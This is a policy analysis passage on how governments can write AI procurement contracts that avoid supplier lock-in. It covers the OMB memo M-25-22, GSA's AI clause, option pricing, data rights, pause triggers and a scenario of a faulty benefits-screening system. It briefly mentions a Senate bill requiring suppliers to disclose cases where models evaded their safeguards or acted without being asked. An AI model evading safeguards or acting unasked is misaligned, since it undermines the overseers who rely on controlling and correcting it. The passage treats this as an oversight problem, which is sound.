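Past programmes give the rivalry argument mixed support. The Soviet threat did not save the B-1 bomber in 1977, and helped to revive it only after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Rivalry seems to protect a category of spending fairly steadily, but a particular product only when an event makes that product look urgent.

People who expect AI spending to be easier to stop argue that it creates few permanent jobs, that several firms can supply a good model, and that the public is wary. The Pentagon replaced Claude, which supports the point about suppliers, but it went on buying AI, so an easy change of supplier is weak evidence that anyone could cut total spending. Public wariness is also weak evidence, because most of it concerns data centres near people's homes, and a voter who objects to one may never have heard of Maven.

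The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. Current evidence suggests that governments can drop one supplier's model more easily than a weapon, but that a platform in daily use is about as hard to remove as a weapon. It is much less certain whether governments could cut overall AI spending, because none has seriously tried.

| What to watch | If AI spending is harder to stop | If it is easier to stop |
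| --- | --- | --- |
| Who restores money when someone cuts an AI budget line | Members with no site or supplier at home, citing China | Only members from host districts, or nobody |
| What happens to total spending after an agency drops a supplier | It continues with a rival | It falls |
| Local opinion five years after a data centre opens | Officials defend its tax payments | Residents still want it closed |
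| The NHS platform in March 2029 | Another extension, or Palantir wins again | A different supplier takes over |

The first row is the most useful, and Congress can soon provide evidence on it. The 2027 request for the budget line that pays for Maven is over eight times the 2026 figure. If the committees trim the request and nobody objects, Maven has less support in Congress than we would expect from its number of users. If they approve it in full, the result is harder to interpret, because members may just think that Maven works.

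## Writing a contract that can be cut back, and using its terms

NHS England committed to only three firm years with Palantir and secured the right to export its data, but it had no replacement ready as its first chance to leave approached. Good terms make leaving possible and cheaper, but somebody still has to prepare for the exit and decide to leave. The official who drafts the contract can make both easier.

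### The US rules in December 2026

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB) known as M-25-22, sets the general rules for buying AI. GSA has added a standard clause for language models bought through its contracts. Two bills in Congress could add more.

| Rule | Status | Purchases it covers | What it does about lock-in |
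| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-25-22 | In force for new solicitations, and for options taken up on older contracts, since 30 September 2025 | Most agencies, but not intelligence agencies or national security systems | Requires contract terms that keep switching affordable |
| GSA's AI clause | In force since 19 October 2026, with formal rule-making to follow | Language models bought through GSA contracts | Gives the government a right to suspend a model, and notice of harmful changes |
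| Senate bill on Pentagon AI suppliers | Proposed in October 2026 | Firms with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more | Requires regular safety reports |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 | Unfinished in early November | The Pentagon | Depends on the final text |

M-25-22 gives examples of terms meant to prevent lock-in, such as portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, transparent pricing and help for the next supplier. It doesn't prescribe wording, so an agency can comply with a weak clause.

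The exemption for national security systems matters more. This legal category covers intelligence, command and weapons systems but not routine finance, logistics or personnel software. The Maven Smart System is therefore almost certainly exempt, although it is probably the Pentagon's hardest AI platform to remove. The rules might have covered the Army's Vantage platform, but the Army signed its agreement with Palantir two months before they took effect. M-25-22 also suggests favouring suppliers that neither offer bulk discounts nor demand minimum spending, because both terms encourage agencies to rely on one firm. The Army's discount from Palantir grows as it buys more.

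GSA's clause went through three versions. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. It would have let the government use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies, extending the Pentagon's demand in the Claude dispute to civilian agencies.

In June GSA revised its proposed AI contract clause. The new version limits the licence to the work described in each contract (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026), drops the ban on refusals (Wiley, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, 2026), and gives suppliers written notice and a chance to fix faults before a termination for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

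Suppliers still objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 comments. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that GSA had no authority to issue it and that a platform provider can't be responsible for models it doesn't control. Nvidia complained that the duties would fall on publishers of open models who never receive government data. PSC (2026), the contractors' association, asked for a phased timetable.

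A platform such as Maven hosts models from several firms, and the agency may have no contract with any of them. Palantir is right that it can't guarantee how another firm's model will behave, but it can still promise to report faults and to disconnect a model on request.

The final version met some of these objections. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. GSA also exempted fully open models from some rules on foreign control, but not models whose makers publish only the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The government also gained the power to suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause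 overrides conflicting terms of service and covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature.

The House and Senate versions of the defence authorisation act would each approve about $1.15 trillion, and the Senate version includes provisions on AI (Coalition for Government Procurement). In early November, PSC head Jim Carroll still expected work on the act to begin "almost immediately" (Federal News Network, *The terms that govern how companies bring innovation to government*, 2026). Anyone signing a Pentagon contract this winter should check the act's final text first.

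### Short terms with options

Yearly options protect an agency from paying for years of a system it no longer wants, but suppliers usually charge more for them.

Suppose a firm offers three years of an AI service for $240 million, payable in full whatever happens, or the same service for $100 million a year with an option to leave each year. The only likely stopping point is after the first year. With the options, the agency pays $100 million if it stops and $300 million if it continues. If *p* is the chance of stopping, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

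100*p* + 300(1 − *p*) = 300 − 200*p*

This is less than 240 when *p* is greater than 0.3, or 30%.

| Chance of stopping after year one | Expected cost with yearly options | Cost of the three-year commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $300 million | $240 million |
| 10% | $280 million | $240 million |
| 30% | $240 million | $240 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $240 million |

The options cost $60 million extra if the agency stays and save $140 million if it leaves, so they break even on expected cost when the chance of leaving is 30% (60 / (60 + 140)).

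If the agency has the same chance of stopping after year one as after year two, options are cheaper than a long contract once that chance exceeds about 22%. If the agency could leave the long contract after year one by paying half of what remained, options would be cheaper only above 50%. An official should therefore ask the supplier to price an exit from the long contract before paying for options.

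Agencies had retired three of the 13 AI purchases that GAO examined, or 23%. Using that rate as a rough guess at the chance of stopping, the options would cost $14 million more than the commitment on average. An agency might still pay the $14 million, because the commitment also affects the later decision about whether to stop. An official who finds a fault after year one would save $200 million by stopping under the options, but nothing under the commitment, because the agency has to pay either way.

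Renewal options don't work as a check when officials exercise them by habit. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, found that state AI contracts in one large dataset averaged seven years. In one of their examples, a fraud-detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused more than 34,000 people between 2013 and 2015. The state didn't replace it until 2022, and then signed a ten-year contract with the new supplier. Neither contract required meaningful bias tests or independent audits of the system's performance. Kim and Kesari propose the rule "no test, no renewal", which would make officials base each renewal on evidence.

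### Several suppliers

An agency that uses two suppliers can drop one without stopping work. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks. Several of these eight companies mainly sell chips or cloud services, so there are fewer than eight substitutes for any one model.

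The extra cost of a second supplier can be modest. If an agency spends $100 million a year and moves a fifth of the work to a supplier that charges 10% more, it pays $2 million more a year, plus the cost of testing and approving a second product. It may also lose a volume discount from the first supplier.

The arrangement fails if the second supplier holds a contract but gets no real work, because its product will have no trained users or working data connections when the agency needs it. The contract should therefore guarantee the second supplier a share of ordinary tasks. An agency that uses two models on one company's platform still has only one platform supplier.

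### Rights to data and interfaces

An agency that doesn't own its data, or can't export it in a usable form, can't drop the supplier without losing its records. FEMA officials told GAO that they couldn't share the results of a disaster-damage model with federal and state partners because FEMA hadn't obtained the necessary rights when it awarded the contract. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who ran their own part of Maven, held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting staff and still wanted more training.

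GSA's March draft contains export wording that contract writers can borrow. It required tools to export all government data, including uploaded documents and past conversations, in open formats such as JSON, with enough structure to rebuild the records in another system. It also required open interfaces through which other software can use the product.

Rights to use and maintain a system don't normally include the right to upgrade it. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon usually acquires the data it needs to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train users. The original maker has therefore tended to keep the upgrade work. GAO reported in 2006 that missing data rights had limited the Army's and Air Force's choices for maintaining systems including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. The lack of upgrade rights is a bigger problem for AI because suppliers replace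 models often.

Suppliers charge for these rights, and some refuse to sell them. An agency gets the best price while rivals are still bidding, so it should ask each bidder to price the rights separately. The June draft of GSA's clause also protected suppliers' source code, model weights and trade secrets, so an agency with full rights to its data may still have no right to the model that produced it.

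An export clause can also fail because nobody tries it until the contract is ending. If staff loaded a sample of the exported data into a rival product every year, they could find problems while the supplier still had a reason to fix them.

### The right to test each new version

A supplier can replace the model behind a service without the agency buying anything new. If the supplier withdraws the old version immediately, the agency has to choose between an untested system and none.

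Under M-25-22, contracts must let agencies test AI systems regularly on data the supplier can't see, and suppliers must provide the necessary access and time. The memo only encourages agencies to demand a return to the previous version when a new one fails. GSA's March draft required suppliers to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new versions side by side for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, reports that the final clause still links notice, access to the new model and testing by the buyer, and recommends that private companies do the same.

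Thirty days may be enough to discover that a new version is worse, but it isn't enough to replace it. Even the Pentagon took months to replace Claude in Maven. The contract should let the agency keep the old version until a replacement passes its tests, up to a fixed time limit. The supplier will charge for keeping the old model running for one customer.

The final clause also gives suppliers seven days to report a material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful, so users may already be relying on the worse version when the notice arrives.

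Some agencies never acquire the right to test the AI they buy. To meet its deadlines, FEMA bought an AI tool for hazard planning through an existing contract, and then couldn't require the supplier to test the tool after the award. Other agencies lack the staff to do the testing. Officials who oversee software that detects cyberattacks told GAO that a shortage of data scientists and security experts had delayed their work. An agency that negotiates the right to test also has to budget for the staff who will use it.

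### Named events that trigger a review or pause

During a crisis, the supplier, the users and the programme office will all have reasons to argue that a fault isn't serious enough to stop work. If the contract lists the faults that justify stopping, they have less to argue about. Neither current rule includes such a list. Under M-25-22, agencies should set criteria for retiring a system "where practicable", and GSA's clause gives a right to suspend but no criteria for using it.

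The Senate bill, proposed by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, offers a better starting point. Large AI suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon about security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, and about serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. They would also disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The bill mainly covers disclosure, so a contract writer who borrows its list has to add what happens after a supplier reports a problem.

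Some triggers need numbers. If a system normally gets 2% of cases wrong and the contract calls for a pause when the error rate in a test is 3% or higher, the size of the test matters a great deal.

| Cases in each test | False alarm when the error rate is still 2% | Missed problem when the error rate has doubled to 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | About 1 test in 12 | About 1 test in 10 |
| 2,000 | Fewer than 1 test in 300 | About 1 test in 100 |

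With monthly tests of 500 cases, the agency would pause a healthy system about once a year. After a few such pauses, staff would probably start ignoring the trigger. A larger test costs more but avoids most false alarms.

Contracts should also settle who pays while a system is paused, for example by giving the agency a credit for time it has paid for in advance. The official who can waive a pause shouldn't also run the programme. It is safest for the pause to start automatically and for a restart to require a signed reason from someone outside the programme office.

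### Public ownership of critical infrastructure

A government that owns its data centre, or the software that connects its data to commercial models, can change suppliers without needing another owner's permission. It can also run open-weight models on its own machines, where no company can withdraw them. Nvidia and more than 230 other companies made this case for open-weight models in a letter they signed in July. All of them had commercial reasons to sign, but the argument is sound.

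Ownership reduces the supplier's power but can make the financial lock-in worse. In the invented data-hall example, the building, power and chips cost $600 million and running them costs $25 million a year. Over ten years, the agency would pay $850 million as an owner or $1 billion as a tenant. If it stopped after three years, it would pay a total of $675 million as an owner or $500 million as a tenant with a five-year firm term. Owning would then be worse unless the agency could sell the hall for at least $175 million.

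Public ownership does not remove political support. The government owned the tank plant in Lima, Ohio, and Congress still protected it. It therefore makes sense for agencies to own the parts that every supplier has to connect to, such as the data store, interfaces and test environment. They can rent the chips, which lose value quickly and are also wanted by other customers.

### When a serious risk appears in year two

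Suppose an agency chose the yearly options. Fifteen months in, testers find that the system sometimes invents records when it screens people for benefits, though it summarises documents well. The agency should start with the step that is fastest and needs the fewest people to agree.

| Step | Who must agree |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Pause the risky use | The official who authorised the system to run. The supplier has no say if the contract includes a right to suspend. |
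| 2. Find out how far the fault reaches | The programme manager, with records and test access from the supplier |
| 3. Narrow the contract's scope | The contracting officer, and often the supplier |
| 4. Let the option lapse | The contracting officer, usually on the programme office's advice |
| 5. Ask Congress to restrict funds | The agency's head and the White House budget office to make the request, then both chambers and the president |

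**Pause.** The agency should stop the screening on the day it confirms the fault and leave the summaries running if tests show they are unaffected. Staff need a manual procedure ready for this. The agency shouldn't wait for the supplier to act, because most federal contracts require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, so even a firm that discovers the danger itself may be unable to withdraw.

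The programme manager should investigate by asking the supplier for logs and test results, and should warn any other agency that uses the same model. The supplier can then propose a repair, which the agency tests on its own data.

If the repair fails, the contracting officer narrows the contract by removing screening. Changing a contract for commercial products usually requires the supplier's signature. If the supplier refuses, the officer can end that part of the contract for convenience.

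If the fault affects the whole system, the agency can let the third-year option lapse without anyone's consent. It has nine months left to prepare. A replacement that takes eight months would arrive in time, but one that takes 16 months would leave staff without a system for seven. Many service contracts allow an extension of up to six months, which would shorten the gap to about one month. An extension makes sense only if the agency can use the old system safely for some tasks.

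The agency can ask Congress to forbid spending on a named use until an independent test shows that the fault is gone, much as Congress withheld most of the F-22's parts money until the president made a decision. The request is most useful when the agency's leaders may reverse the pause, or when Congress has provided money specifically for this product and the agency can't withhold it on its own. This is also the slowest step, so the agency should begin drafting the request during the investigation. If the agency's leaders won't ask, an inspector general or GAO can give the evidence to the congressional committees.

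### Objections to flexible contracts

Suppliers argue that they can't build without firm commitments. This is convincing for a data centre designed for one customer, where the government should guarantee enough years to cover most of the cost, but much less so for software that a firm already sells elsewhere. Palantir, for example, signed a ten-year agreement in which the Army promised to buy only a small minimum. Some companies warned GSA that its AI clause might drive them to seek government work outside its contracts. It is easy to make such a threat in a public comment, so the better evidence will be whether firms leave GSA's contracts now that the clause applies. If many do, agencies will have fewer suppliers to choose from, although the clause was meant to reduce lock-in.

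A more serious worry is that officials can use the same terms to punish a supplier for its politics. An agency that can suspend a model at any time can suspend it because of what the company's executives said. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports relief that GSA had removed most of its language on "unbiased AI principles". But the clause still lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, feared this could serve as a pretext for rejecting a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text left less room for political abuse than earlier drafts, but still left some.

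Making suspension harder would weaken the protection against dangerous systems, so the safeguard against abuse should apply after the suspension. The agency could suspend a system at once, but within two weeks it would have to publish a reason tied to a named event or test result, and it would have to let the supplier reply. An official with a real safety concern would have little trouble meeting that rule. The rule wouldn't prevent every abuse, because an agency can let an option lapse without giving a reason.

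Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that contracts are a poor substitute for law because they bind only the parties who signed them, and disputes usually end in a payment long after the disputed use. In OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, the limits refer to laws and policies that the government interprets. After a public backlash, OpenAI added a ban on "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman warns that the ban may not cover information about Americans that the system produces as a by-product of another task.

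The current federal rules have a similar weakness. M-25-22 replaced an earlier budget-office memo, and a later administration can replace it. GSA can rescind its clause without a vote in Congress.

Kim and Kesari argue for using contracts because agencies can improve them without waiting for legislation, and the same few suppliers will face the new terms repeatedly. Their argument and Tillipman's mostly concern different problems. A contract can protect the government from its supplier by securing data, tests and an inexpensive exit. It does little to protect the public from a government that wants to keep using a dangerous system, because the government can waive its own rights. Protecting the public requires Congress to write limits into law, and limits in an annual funding act usually need to be renewed each year.
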